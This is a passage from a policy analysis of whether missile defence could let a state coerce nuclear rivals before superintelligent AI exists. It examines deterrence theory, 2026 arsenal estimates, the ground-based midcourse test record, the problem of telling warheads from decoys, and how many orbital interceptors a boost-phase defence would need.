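# Missile defence as a source of coercive power before superintelligence: technical feasibility and nuclear deterrence

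## The claim, and how nuclear deterrence works now

Missile defence is the attempt to destroy ballistic missiles, or the nuclear warheads they carry, before they reach their targets. The United States has worked on it for more than 65 years and spent about $400 billion. The American Physical Society, the main professional body of US physicists, reviewed that work in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) and concluded that no system so far had proved effective against a realistic attack with intercontinental missiles. The large nuclear powers are therefore safe from one another chiefly because an attacker could expect to lose its own cities in return.

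A state that could intercept almost everything its rivals fired might press them for concessions, knowing that they could no longer answer with a nuclear threat. Whether any state could do this without superintelligent AI depends as much on how governments behave when frightened as on physics and money.

### Retaliation and what it rules out

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, the expected loss comes from a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it can use them. A second strike is secure if no first strike could prevent it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that while two powers both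 keep a secure second strike, a first strike by either would be suicidal.

Deterrence depends less on the size of an arsenal than on how much of it would survive an attack. The United States spreads its weapons over underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that drive from one hiding place to another, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Even a small surviving force can be enough to deter an attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists about four warheads on each of the 16 missiles in a Borei-class submarine, Russia's newest type, so a single surviving submarine could fire about 64 warheads at the attacker's cities.

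Coercion covers two kinds of threat. Deterrence tries to stop a rival from acting (do not cross this border, or we will strike). Compellence tries to make it act or give something up (pull your troops out, or we will strike). Mutual vulnerability allows both but limits what they can achieve. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed with Lalwani, traced the usual account to the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis. Once both sides have nuclear weapons, the outcome of a dispute depends less on who has more weapons or the larger economy than on who will run the greater risk of nuclear war. That depends a good deal on who cares more about the matter in dispute, and a state has strong reason to accept more risk when a demand threatens its territory or its government's survival. Winter-Levy gave the example of Russia. The US economy is roughly 15 times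 larger and US conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on anything Moscow considers vital.

Suppose a state would gain G from a rival's concession, but pressing for it creates a probability p of a nuclear war in which the state would lose L. Pressing makes sense only if, roughly, G > p × L. When the rival has a secure second strike, L is the loss of the country's main cities, so even a 1% chance of war rules out most demands. The rival can also raise p on purpose, by putting its forces on alert or moving weapons forward. Leaders don't do this sum, but the logic is the one Winter-Levy described. A defence that worked would shrink L, so the state could tolerate a much higher p, and the rival's main way of resisting would lose its effect.

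Even now, nuclear deterrence does not protect all of a state's interests. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that US nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. The invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States, and Moscow had no reason to believe that Washington would risk a Russian counterstrike over it. Proxy wars between nuclear powers generally stay conventional, and the side with the better conventional forces can expect to win them. A nuclear state can lose influence, allies and distant wars while its deterrent stays intact. A missile shield would have to add power over the core interests that a rival would otherwise defend with nuclear threats.

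Lalwani named three ways to take away a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once (a "splendid first strike"), disable the networks through which leaders order a launch, or build defences good enough that the rival's threat to retaliate was no longer credible. These methods can reinforce one another, since a defence has fewer warheads to stop if an attack has already destroyed some.

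### How a missile flies

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts, like a thrown stone. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) have ranges above 5,500 kilometres and are launched from silos or trucks on land. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) are launched at sea, so a defender cannot know in advance where they will come from. The warhead is the nuclear explosive and the heat-shielded vehicle that carries it back through the atmosphere. One missile may hold several warheads, each with its own target, and a defender who destroys the missile before it releases them stops them all. Missiles can also release decoys to confuse the defender's sensors or use up its interceptors.

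A missile from North Korea would cover the 11,000 kilometres to Boston in about 40 minutes, by the American Physical Society's reckoning. Lalwani put the flight time of most land-based missiles between the United States and Russia or China at roughly 30. The flight has three parts:

- Boost phase. The engines burn for three to five minutes and leave a bright plume. The target is conspicuous and still in one piece, but a defender has to reach it before the engines stop, and it is usually over or near the attacker's own territory.
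- Midcourse phase. The last engine shuts down and the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes (the figure for a flight from North Korea to the continental United States), along with spent rocket parts and any decoys. Because no air slows the lighter objects, they all keep pace with one another.
- Terminal phase. At an altitude of about 100 kilometres the warhead meets the atmosphere, and less than a minute later it reaches its target. Interceptors for this phase must stand very close to whatever they protect.

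### Arsenals and defences in 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute publishes yearly estimates of every nuclear arsenal. The figures below are its estimates for January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). The stockpile column excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | Warheads in military stockpile | Warheads on ballistic missiles | ICBM launchers | SLBM launchers |
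|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | about 1,370 | 400 | 280 |
| Russia | 4,400 | about 1,596 | 324 | 208 |
| China | 620 | perhaps 34 | 475 | 72 |
| North Korea | about 60 | none known | number unknown | none operational |

The United States and Russia could both put more warheads on their missiles than they do now. Each US ICBM carries one warhead, but half of them can carry up to three. New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia could enlarge its deployed force by up to 60 percent by loading warheads from storage. They expect this to take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines and possibly several years for all the ICBMs. Russia says it will keep to the treaty's limits for now.

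China has more ICBM launchers than either, but it keeps most of its warheads in storage, apart from the missiles. Its stockpile grew from about 600 to about 620 warheads during 2025. About 320 of its launchers are for the silo-based DF-31B missile, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) estimates that China has produced about half of the warheads it will eventually assign to them. Kristensen and Korda list four types of operational North Korean ICBM that could carry nuclear weapons, but there is no public evidence that the country has a working warhead for an ICBM. All these numbers are estimates, and the Chinese and North Korean ones are by far the least certain.

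A few deliberately limited defences stand against these forces. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed Washington and Moscow only small systems from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002. The United States now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, designed to hit warheads in midcourse. According to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026), it built them with states such as North Korea and Iran in mind. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, judged in *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its review of the 2025 fiscal year, that this system can defend the country against "a small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures. But the American Physical Society calls present US capabilities low. President Trump's Golden Dome programme would add further layers on the ground and in orbit. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard in April that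 the programme's purposes include defence against "coercive attacks".

Russia defends Moscow with the A-135 system, whose 68 Gazelle interceptors carry nuclear warheads. An upgraded version, the A-235, was due to enter service by the end of 2025, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign that it had.

### Why the AI debate asks about missile defence

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Writers on AI often expect whoever builds superintelligence first to gain such an advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the few to apply this idea to nuclear forces, expects superintelligent systems to find a rival's weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

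Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argue that the value of a lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives. By AGI they mean systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a lower bar than superintelligence. If deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. It may win proxy wars and push the loser out of distant regions, but it cannot safely invade a state that can still launch a second strike. If AGI breaks deterrence, the first state to have AGI could demand tribute from the others or annex their land, and rivals who saw this coming would take dangerous measures to keep their weapons usable. Goldstein and Salib do not claim to know which will happen. They think Aschenbrenner could be right, but they also warn against assuming AI systems "certain to be capable of anything,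 no matter how difficult".

The argument is conditional and holds up, but it leaves open how and when deterrence might fail. If only superintelligence could neutralise a second-strike capability, a nuclear state that fell behind in AI could still refuse the gravest demands until superintelligence arrived, however weak its economy and army had become. If a large enough missile defence could do so sooner, a state with strong industry and very good AI short of superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage earlier, and its rivals would have cause for alarm earlier too. The missile-defence route is also easier to examine, because engineers know how fast missiles fly and have decades of intercept tests to study, whereas nobody can put a limit on what a superintelligence might invent.

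### Four conditions

For a shield to give its owner coercive power over nuclear rivals, all of the following would have to be true:

1. The defence stops nearly all of the warheads that rivals can launch.
2. Rivals cannot restore their ability to retaliate in time.
3. The remaining risk is low enough to make the defended state's threats believable.
4. Rivals yield, instead of fighting or striking early.

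The standard is as high as "nearly all" because a single warhead can do so much damage. The American Physical Society estimates that one explosion over a major US city could kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles to rubble. It adds that a defence against nuclear missiles protects decisively only once it is nearly perfect, but affects rivals' behaviour and the arms race immediately.

A shield that meets this standard when it is completed may not meet it five years later, because rivals can watch its construction and have the money and engineers to respond. "In time" therefore means before the defended state has made its demands and secured what it wanted. The contest is over whether one side can add interceptors faster than the other can add warheads, decoys or ways around the shield.

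Whether threats are believable depends partly on engineering and partly on what people on both sides think. The defended state's leader must trust the shield enough to risk the country's cities on it, and the rival must believe that the leader does. A shield that would work therefore gives little leverage if no president would rely on it. If both governments wrongly believe a shield works, it gives leverage until someone tests it.

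A rival that believes the threat can give way, but it can also refuse and accept a war it expects to lose, or deliver a nuclear weapon by a means that missile defences do not cover, such as an underwater drone. Or it can act before the shield is finished, while its missiles can still get through.

Every condition must hold, so the overall probability is the product of the conditions' probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. For illustration, four conditions at 70 percent each give about 24 percent, but the conditions are not independent. An enormous industrial lead, for instance, might both improve the shield and make it harder for rivals to catch up, so multiplying four separate pessimistic guesses could understate the overall probability.

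The answer may also differ by rival. North Korea has about 60 warheads, perhaps none of which can reach the United States, while Russia has about 1,600 already on missiles. A defence might give its owner leverage over North Korea but not over Russia. That would have some value, but a decisive strategic advantage requires the chain to hold against every nuclear rival at once.

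## Interceptors that aim at warheads in space or near the target

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the only system in place to stop an intercontinental missile aimed at the US mainland. It consists of 44 interceptors in Alaska and California and the sensors that guide them. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a guided device 1.4 metres long that carries no explosive and has to hit the warhead in space. If the two meet at 10 kilometres per second, each kilogram of the kill vehicle has about as much kinetic energy as the explosion of 12 kilograms of TNT releases. This is enough to wreck the warhead, but only if the kill vehicle hits it directly.

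### From launch to collision

For a missile from North Korea, the American Physical Society describes roughly this sequence:

1. Within a minute of launch, satellites pick up the heat of the engines. Radars in Japan and on nearby warships start to follow the missile.
2. The engines stop, and the missile releases its warhead and any decoys. Engineers call these objects, with the rocket debris that drifts along, the threat cloud.
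3. Large radars in Alaska, California and elsewhere track the cloud. Since nothing slows it down, computers can work out where it will be many minutes later and find a point that an interceptor can reach at the same moment as the warhead.
4. Soldiers fire one or more interceptors at that point. Each rocket reaches about 7.2 kilometres per second and then releases its kill vehicle.
5. Other radars examine the cloud more closely to find the warhead. Controllers pass on what they can, but present kill vehicles can take in little new data after release.
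6. About a minute before impact, the objects appear in the kill vehicle's infrared sensor as points of light. Its computer compares them with stored information about how the warhead ought to look, and selects one.
7. Thrusters push the kill vehicle into the path of the selected object. The sensor cannot make out the object's shape until the last few seconds.
8. Radars and satellites look for evidence of a hit. The satellite sensors detect flashes, and it is unclear whether they could tell a destroyed warhead from a destroyed piece of rocket.

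At these speeds, a timing error of one ten-thousandth of a second puts the kill vehicle off by a metre, about the length of the warhead. Engineers have achieved such collisions often enough to show that they are possible. Choosing the right target is harder, and hitting a decoy leaves the warhead on course.

### Warheads among decoys

Light and heavy objects move alike in space, so a defender can hardly tell a warhead from a foil balloon by its motion.

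*Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) is a standard reference on the problem. Written while the Clinton administration was planning the system that became GMD, it tests the plan on paper against a small attack that uses three countermeasures. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group that organised the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, any state able to deploy a long-range missile could use all three. The American Physical Society, which still relies on this work, holds that balloons of aluminised plastic can match a warhead in radar, infrared and visible light, and that one missile could release many of them.

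The kill vehicle's sensor detects heat, so a decoy has to have a plausible temperature. A heavy warhead cools slowly, while an empty balloon quickly settles at a temperature that depends on sunlight and its coating. But an attacker can choose the coating or put a small heater inside. The attacker could also wrap the warhead in a cold cover, making it too dim for the sensor to detect until very late.

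Disguising the warhead as a decoy may be easier still. The attacker puts the warhead inside a balloon and releases it with many empty balloons that differ in shape, coating and temperature. A defender looking for an object of known size and warmth will not find one. If the balloon is large, the kill vehicle may also pierce it and miss the warhead inside. The American Physical Society adds that an attacker could test this method in ground facilities without anyone noticing, whereas decoys built to look like warheads might need flight tests.

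An attacker can also confuse radars with chaff, clouds of thin metal strips that fill the area with reflections, and with jammers, which hide the real echoes in noise. Blowing up the last rocket stage leaves pieces that look about as large to a radar as a warhead. North Korea has already shown that it can break up a stage deliberately.

Interceptors are scarce, and operators would fire four or five at every object they could not rule out as a warhead. If ten missiles each released one warhead and nine convincing balloons, the defender would face 100 objects and need at least 400 interceptors.

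An attacker can also target the sensors. North Korean short- and intermediate-range missiles can reach the radars in Japan, and a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere would affect many sensors at once. The American Physical Society gives the example of a one-megaton warhead exploding at an altitude of 400 kilometres, which would create a region of ionised gas more than 400 kilometres wide. Within 15 minutes, that region would stretch from below 300 to nearly 1,000 kilometres in altitude. The gas weakens radar signals in inverse proportion to the square of their frequency, so a 1-gigahertz signal is weakened 100 times as much as a 10-gigahertz one. The large early-warning radars use low frequencies and would lose track of anything inside or behind the cloud. Higher-frequency radars might keep track for part of the flight, but would be less able to tell objects apart. North Korea's largest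 nuclear test had an estimated yield of 140 to 250 kilotons, so the effect of its weapon would presumably be weaker than in this example. The American Physical Society nonetheless thinks that North Korea could potentially defeat any current or planned midcourse defence in this way.

Critics of the 2000 study objected that it set no limit on the attacker's skill, since a state that could build a long-range missile might still fail to make good decoys. A member of the study's panel defended its method in the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*. He argued that analysts should ask what a country is capable of building, because it can develop countermeasures unseen. The panel assumed that a country skilled at building missiles would also be skilled at building countermeasures.

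The objection still has some force for North Korea. In June 2024 it said it had tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but video from the South Korean military suggests that the test failed. The objection is much weaker for Russia and China. US intelligence judged in 1999 that both had been working on countermeasures for decades, and a state that wanted a decisive strategic advantage would have to defeat both.

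### What better sensors can do

Supporters of missile defence reply that no decoy copies a warhead perfectly. A balloon may wobble or cool differently, and a sensitive enough sensor may detect the difference if it can observe the balloon for long enough. The smallest distance a radar can distinguish along its line of sight is ΔR = c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in its signal. With a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz, ΔR is 15 centimetres, fine enough to show some structure on an object a metre long. Wide bandwidths are easier to achieve at high frequencies, which is one reason designers favour the X band (8 to 12 gigahertz).

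The US National Academies recommended in 2012 that the Pentagon redesign GMD so that several X-band radars would watch the likely flight paths, infrared sensors would observe the same objects, and the kill vehicle would receive the combined data in flight. Commanders could then fire once, check the result and fire again only if necessary. The Pentagon chose smaller improvements. Its new Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska can follow several missiles at once, but it works at a lower frequency than X-band (2 to 4 gigahertz) and so gives a coarser picture. The large US X-band radar on a floating platform in the Pacific has a view too narrow for watching several missiles at once.

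Lieutenant General Heath Collins (2026), director of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told a House subcommittee in April that the Space Force had since taken over the Alaska radar after a successful flight test the previous summer. In the same test, a new method of classifying objects worked well on an older early-warning radar, and the agency plans to extend it to the others. The agency has also improved discrimination in the existing system. It plans to launch two prototype satellites in 2029 to track missiles from launch to re-entry and distinguish lethal objects from harmless ones.

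Collins gave no figure for how often these sensors pick out the right object, and none of the sensor results he listed was an intercept of a warhead hidden among realistic decoys. Secret results of this kind may exist, but earlier attempts do not inspire much confidence. The Pentagon ended a missile-tracking satellite programme in 2013, partly because the satellites would have flown too far from the missiles to tell objects apart, and a plan to do this with lasers on drones had lost its funding by the 2022 budget request.

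Lamb and Grego (2025) conclude in *Golden Dome* that discrimination, the problem of telling warheads from decoys, "remains unsolved". They also led the American Physical Society's study, so the two conclusions are not independent. Steve Fetter, one of the physicists behind the 2000 study, worked on the Society's study too. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in 2011 that the system's success depended on discrimination, and the National Academies called it the most formidable challenge in midcourse defence.

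### The test record of the ground-based system

The Pentagon ran 20 intercept tests of GMD between October 1999 and December 2023, and 11 destroyed their targets, which gives the often-quoted success rate of 55 percent. *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021) lists the first 19. The table groups all 20 by type of kill vehicle. "CE" stands for "capability enhancement", the Pentagon's label for successive versions.

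| Kill vehicle | Years | Tests | Clear hits | Other objects near the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 1999–2005 | 10 | 5 | One to three balloons in each successful test, all brighter or dimmer than the warhead |
| CE-I | 2006–2013 | 4 | 2, plus one disputed | None in 2006 and 2007; balloons failed to deploy in 2008 |
| CE-II | 2010–2014 | 3 | 1 | Two balloons and a rocket stage in the successful test |
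| CE-II Block 1 | 2017–2023 | 3 | 3 | A rocket stage and probably a small balloon in 2017; a non-warhead object in 2019; undisclosed countermeasures in 2023 |

The Missile Defense Agency counts the disputed 2006 test as a hit, but the Pentagon's testing office scored it "no kill" because the kill vehicle struck only a glancing blow. Counting it as a hit would raise the total to 12 out of 20.

The 55 percent success rate combines four designs, including prototypes that never went on duty, so it doesn't describe any interceptor that would be fired in a war. The newest design has done better, and every test since 2014 has succeeded. But an interceptor that worked only half the time would still have about a one-in-eight chance of hitting three times out of three, so the newer results are encouraging but don't show much about reliability.

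The conditions of the tests matter more than the percentage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016) notes that the first ten tests used prototype or stand-in components and that every interceptor was launched from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. According to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a reference page by the Washington think tank CSIS, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to the target in the first successful test, in 1999, and the kill vehicle then homed in by itself.

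Later tests have used operational interceptors, but the American Physical Society found much that was still scripted:

- In every successful test, the planners chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. The one night launch that Lewis and Grego mark, in December 2002, failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket, so it says nothing about whether darkness would have mattered.
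- When decoys flew, the planners made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference.
- Only two tests, in 2017 and 2019, used targets with the range of an ICBM, and no test has involved several attacking missiles at once.
- Nobody outside the programme knows whether any target has tumbled, as a warhead does if its designers have not made it spin steadily. A tumbling warhead changes in brightness, which makes it harder to recognise.

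The 2019 test came closest to wartime practice. The crew fired two interceptors less than a minute apart at one target. The first destroyed the warhead, and the second hit another object, as planned.

The most recent test, in December 2023, is the best evidence against the critics. The War Zone's *This is exactly how the latest ballistic missile defense test worked* describes a hit on an intermediate-range missile that used countermeasures, but nobody has disclosed what they were. A balloon much brighter than the warhead and a balloon with the warhead inside it would both count as countermeasures, but only a test with the second kind would answer the critics.

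Twenty GMD tests in 25 years is a slow pace. The US Navy flew its Trident II submarine missile dozens of times before deploying it, and still tests it about five times a year. GMD tests cost $200 million to $300 million each, and running more would require extra staff and test facilities. The American Physical Society also sees a disincentive to make the tests harder, because the Missile Defense Agency treats successful tests as a message to adversaries, so a failure is politically damaging.

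Haste caused some of the early failures. To meet President George W. Bush's 2004 deadline, the Pentagon exempted the programme from its usual rule that a weapon must pass tests before anyone buys it. Most of the interceptors went into their silos before their design had intercepted a target.

Supporters often cite the larger and better record of all US systems combined. By 2021 the Missile Defense Agency counted 92 successes in 112 attempts to hit a target directly, or 82 percent. These results show that the United States has mastered direct collision, but most of the attempts used interceptors designed to stop shorter-range missiles, which fly more slowly.

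### A ship-based interceptor and a new ground-based one

One such weapon is the SM-3, which the US Navy fires from ships with its Aegis radar and fire-control system. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* lists 15 hits and three misses for one version, Block IA. The newest version, Block IIA, is fast enough that it might defend large areas against ICBMs if fired from ships near the US coast. The navy planned to have 60 ships able to fire missile interceptors by the end of 2023, so using them this way would add far more interceptors than GMD has.

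In November 2020, in a test that Congress had ordered, a ship northeast of Hawaii fired a Block IIA interceptor and destroyed a warhead from a missile of ICBM range. The result was important because the interceptor was not designed for that job. But auditors working for Congress called the conditions highly favourable, and the test still came near the limits of the system. According to the American Physical Society, the agency's director at the time said that the ship had to move to a better position and that the kill vehicle had to steer harder than in any earlier test.

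To protect much of the country, a ship would have to fire on data from distant radars because the range of its own was too short, and after 2020 it was still unclear whether this would work reliably against an ICBM. Decoys would be as much of a problem as they are for GMD. The Missile Defense Agency estimated that a single Aegis site could defend one-fourteenth of the area that GMD covers, although some analysts think it could defend more. Collins reported that Block IIA had since been used in combat for the first time, but the best public evidence that it could help to defend the United States is still one success against an ICBM-range target.

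The Next Generation Interceptor, the planned successor to the GMD interceptor, will carry several kill vehicles, so each interceptor can attack several objects in the same cloud. This eases the shortage of interceptors but does not identify which object is the warhead. The new kill vehicles should also be able to receive more data in flight. Collins expects crews to do most repairs inside the silo within days, whereas an ageing GMD interceptor now has to leave its silo for months. The Pentagon initially planned to have 21 interceptors on duty and 10 for tests, at a lifetime cost of $18 billion.

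The Pentagon wanted the first interceptors in 2028, a schedule that GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, considered optimistic in 2024. Problems with the rocket motors and other parts then delayed the programme by 18 months. Defense One's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026) reported in August that the second-stage motor had fired successfully on a test stand and its casing had passed a burst test. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, expects to complete the main design review by the end of 2026. Collins plans to fly two kill vehicles in 2028, fly the first two complete interceptors in 2029 and deliver the weapon in 2030.

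Production is due to begin in 2028, a year before the first complete interceptor flies. GAO had warned that a serious design flaw could disrupt a plan that overlaps design with production, and GMD's history makes that warning credible. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April that the programme would have an operational capability by the summer of 2028. Its land-based midcourse layer would then still depend on the interceptors now in silos.

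### Defence near the target

The atmosphere largely removes the problem of decoys, because air resistance slows a light balloon far more than a heavy warhead. But light decoys fall behind only in the last ten seconds or so of the terminal phase, which is already very short. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere can also blind the sensors that a terminal defence relies on.

The main US candidate is THAAD (Terminal High-Altitude Area Defense), which the army uses against short- to intermediate-range missiles. It attempts intercepts at altitudes of about 40 to 50 kilometres and distances of up to 200 kilometres. In 2020 the Missile Defense Agency proposed using THAAD against ICBMs, which would have required a much faster interceptor with twice the range. The American Physical Society reports no test of it in that role.

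Such a defence can protect only a small area. As a rough calculation, suppose a battery waits until the atmosphere has removed the decoys and then has ten seconds left. An interceptor that averages 3 kilometres per second can travel 30 kilometres in that time, so the battery protects at most a circle 60 kilometres across. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, which would take some 2,800 such circles even if they could fit together without gaps. If each battery could protect everything within 200 kilometres, about 64 circles would be enough, but the batteries would have to fire before the atmosphere had removed the decoys. The US Army is equipping its eighth THAAD battery, and several of the existing ones are overseas.

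Terminal defence is therefore best suited to small areas, especially missile silos. Silos are hardened, and an attacker trying to disarm its rival has to destroy nearly all of them. If a defence saved only a quarter of the 400 US ICBMs, the United States could still retaliate with 100. That would be enough for the defence to succeed, but the same performance over cities would be a catastrophe. So interceptors of this kind do more to protect a country's own second strike than to block a rival's. Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, told the Senate committee that Golden Dome would protect US second-strike forces as well as the population.

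A capital is harder to defend than a silo, because a city cannot be hardened and a few nuclear explosions would destroy it. Russia defends Moscow anyway. Even a perfect defence of one capital would give its government little power to coerce a rival, because the rival could aim at other cities instead. L in the earlier inequality would therefore fall only slightly.

Guetlein and Senator Angus King argued about this difference in the April hearing. The army expects to spend about $3.5 billion on defending Guam, and King calculated that the $175 billion then associated with Golden Dome would pay for about 50 such defences. Guetlein answered that Guam needs a self-contained point defence, while a country needs an area defence. He compared this to guarding a single jewel versus a whole museum, where protecting the perimeter is enough. He said Golden Dome would cover the entire country, including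 Alaska and Hawaii, by networking many sensors and weapons, but he would not name the weapons in public.

An interceptor that hits a warhead halfway across the Pacific protects every city the warhead might have been heading for, which a battery beside one city cannot do. But defence that covers so wide an area has to intercept either in space, where decoys work, or over the launch site, before the missile has released its decoys.

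## Interceptors in orbit that aim at rising missiles

A missile that is still rising has not reached full speed, and a hit at that stage stops all its warheads and decoys at once. The main argument for interceptors in space in Lockheed Martin's *Extending the Shield Upward* is that one hit during this boost phase therefore achieves as much as a whole barrage later. Against Russia's present force, each hit would remove three warheads on average.

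Interceptors in orbit have little time to hit a rising missile. North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds, by the American Physical Society's estimate. Satellites need about 30 seconds to detect such a missile with confidence, because it first has to climb above any clouds, and about 15 more to determine where it is going. An interceptor that fires at 45 seconds and must hit by 165 has two minutes, so at 4 kilometres per second it can travel at most 480 kilometres. This leaves no time to decide whether the launch is an attack, a test or a satellite launch.

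Ships, aircraft and drones can rarely get close enough to hit a missile while it is still rising. The American Physical Society found no place off the Korean coast from which an interceptor flying at 5 kilometres per second could reach a Hwasong-18 launched from north-central North Korea in time to protect the whole continental United States. Chinese silos lie much further inland. An interceptor in orbit can pass over any country, which is why President Trump, in his 2025 order for what became Golden Dome, asked for space-based interceptors that work in the boost phase.

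### Why most interceptors are out of reach

A satellite in low orbit cannot wait above a launch site. At an altitude of 300 kilometres it travels at nearly 8 kilometres per second and circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, while the planet turns beneath it. Satellites can stay over one spot only at about 36,000 kilometres, which is far too high. At any moment, therefore, nearly all the interceptors are over oceans or other countries. The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors that must be in orbit for one to be within reach of a launch at any moment. It follows from comparing two areas:

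1. Let t be the missile's burn time minus the release time, which is the delay between the missile's launch and the moment the interceptor fires. An interceptor that adds a speed v to its orbital motion can reach anything within v × t of the point where its orbit would have taken it.
2. If the missiles rise from a field of radius r, interceptors within r + v × t of the centre can reach at least some of them. The circle has an area of π(r + v × t)².
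3. Suppose the defender spreads its interceptors evenly between latitude L north and latitude L south. That band has an area of 4πR² × sin(L), where R is the Earth's radius, 6,378 kilometres.
4. Dividing the band by the circle gives the absentee ratio: A = sin(L) × 4R² / (r + v × t)².
5. An interceptor can hit only one missile, so a salvo of M missiles needs M interceptors within reach. The constellation therefore needs N = M × sin(L) × 4R² / (r + v × t)².

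An attacker benefits from launching its missiles at the same time, because the defence then has only the few interceptors already in place to use against all of them. The American Physical Society estimates that fresh interceptors move into place after about 200 seconds, so missiles launched further apart than that would each face a replenished defence.

The physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published a model of this kind in 1990. In September 2026, Lair, Lewis and Stein, analysts at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia, applied it to present-day missiles in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*. They describe the latitude term as the defended part of a hemisphere divided by the whole hemisphere, which equals sin(L). The formula above matches their results for the next two cases to within two interceptors.

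### Four missiles, and 110 silos

The first case is a North Korean base, disguised as a golf course, that could hold four mobile launchers. Its launch pads lie within 0.15 kilometres of their centre, and the country's northern edge is at 42.9 degrees north. To show how much burn time matters, Lair and colleagues assumed a missile that burns for only 100 seconds, which North Korea is not known to have. If an interceptor is released 30 seconds after launch, it has 70 seconds to reach the missile, and at 4 kilometres per second it can travel 280 kilometres. About one interceptor in 1,411 is within that distance, so stopping four missiles would take about 5,600 interceptors in orbit.

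The second case is the Chinese missile field at Hami, which has 110 silos within a radius of about 25 kilometres at 42.45 degrees north. Nobody outside China has published the burn time of the missiles there, so 190 seconds is an estimate based on similar solid-fuel types. With that burn time, t is 160 seconds, the reach is 640 kilometres, and about one interceptor in 248 is close enough. This ratio is far better than in the first case, but the salvo is much larger, so the total is about 27,000 interceptors. Starlink, the largest satellite constellation ever built, had about 10,500 satellites when Lair and colleagues wrote.

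The table changes one assumption at a time. The first five rows are their results, and the last three apply the same formula to other burn times.

| Assumption | Four North Korean missiles | 110 silos at Hami |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: 4 km/s, 30 s release; burn time 100 s (North Korea) or 190 s (Hami) | 5,646 | 27,319 |
| Release after 15 s | 3,830 | 22,985 |
| Release after 45 s | 9,141 | 33,007 |
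| Interceptor speed 6 km/s | 2,510 | 12,452 |
| Interceptor speed 8 km/s | 1,413 | 7,094 |
| Burn time 100 s | 5,646 | about 130,000 |
| Burn time 170 s | about 1,400 | about 35,000 |
| Burn time 250 s | about 570 | about 15,000 |

The size of the constellation varies with the inverse square of the interceptors' reach, so halving their reach roughly quadruples it. A 15-second delay barely changes the size needed against a slow missile but greatly increases it against a fast one. Latitude matters much less, since extending the band to 55.4 degrees, far enough north to cover Russia's heaviest silo-based missiles, adds only about 22 percent.

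Most of the model's simplifications favour the defender. It assumes interceptors reach full speed instantly, and it counts an interceptor at the edge of the circle as available for the whole missile field, although it could reach only the near side. One simplification favours the attacker, because satellites bunch near the northern and southern limits of their orbits and give a field close to those limits better cover than the average. The American Physical Society thinks careful use of this effect might halve the number of interceptors needed, but doubts that a real defence could get the full benefit, because missiles aimed at different American cities pass over different latitudes.

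Sizing the constellation for Hami alone also leaves out a second Chinese field near Yumen, which has 120 silos. The two fields are roughly 400 kilometres apart, so many of the same interceptors would have to cover both. If both fired together, the same method would give a total of about 40,000 interceptors. These figures are based on one interceptor per missile, and firing two at each would double them.

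### Why the American Physical Society's figure is higher

The American Physical Society estimates that the United States would need at least 1,600 interceptors to defend against a single Hwasong-18, or 3,600 if commanders had 30 seconds to decide. A salvo of ten would require about 16,000, or 36,000 with the 30-second decision time. The formula above gives only about 350 for one missile, assuming a 170-second burn, a 30-second release and the same interceptor speed of 4 kilometres per second.

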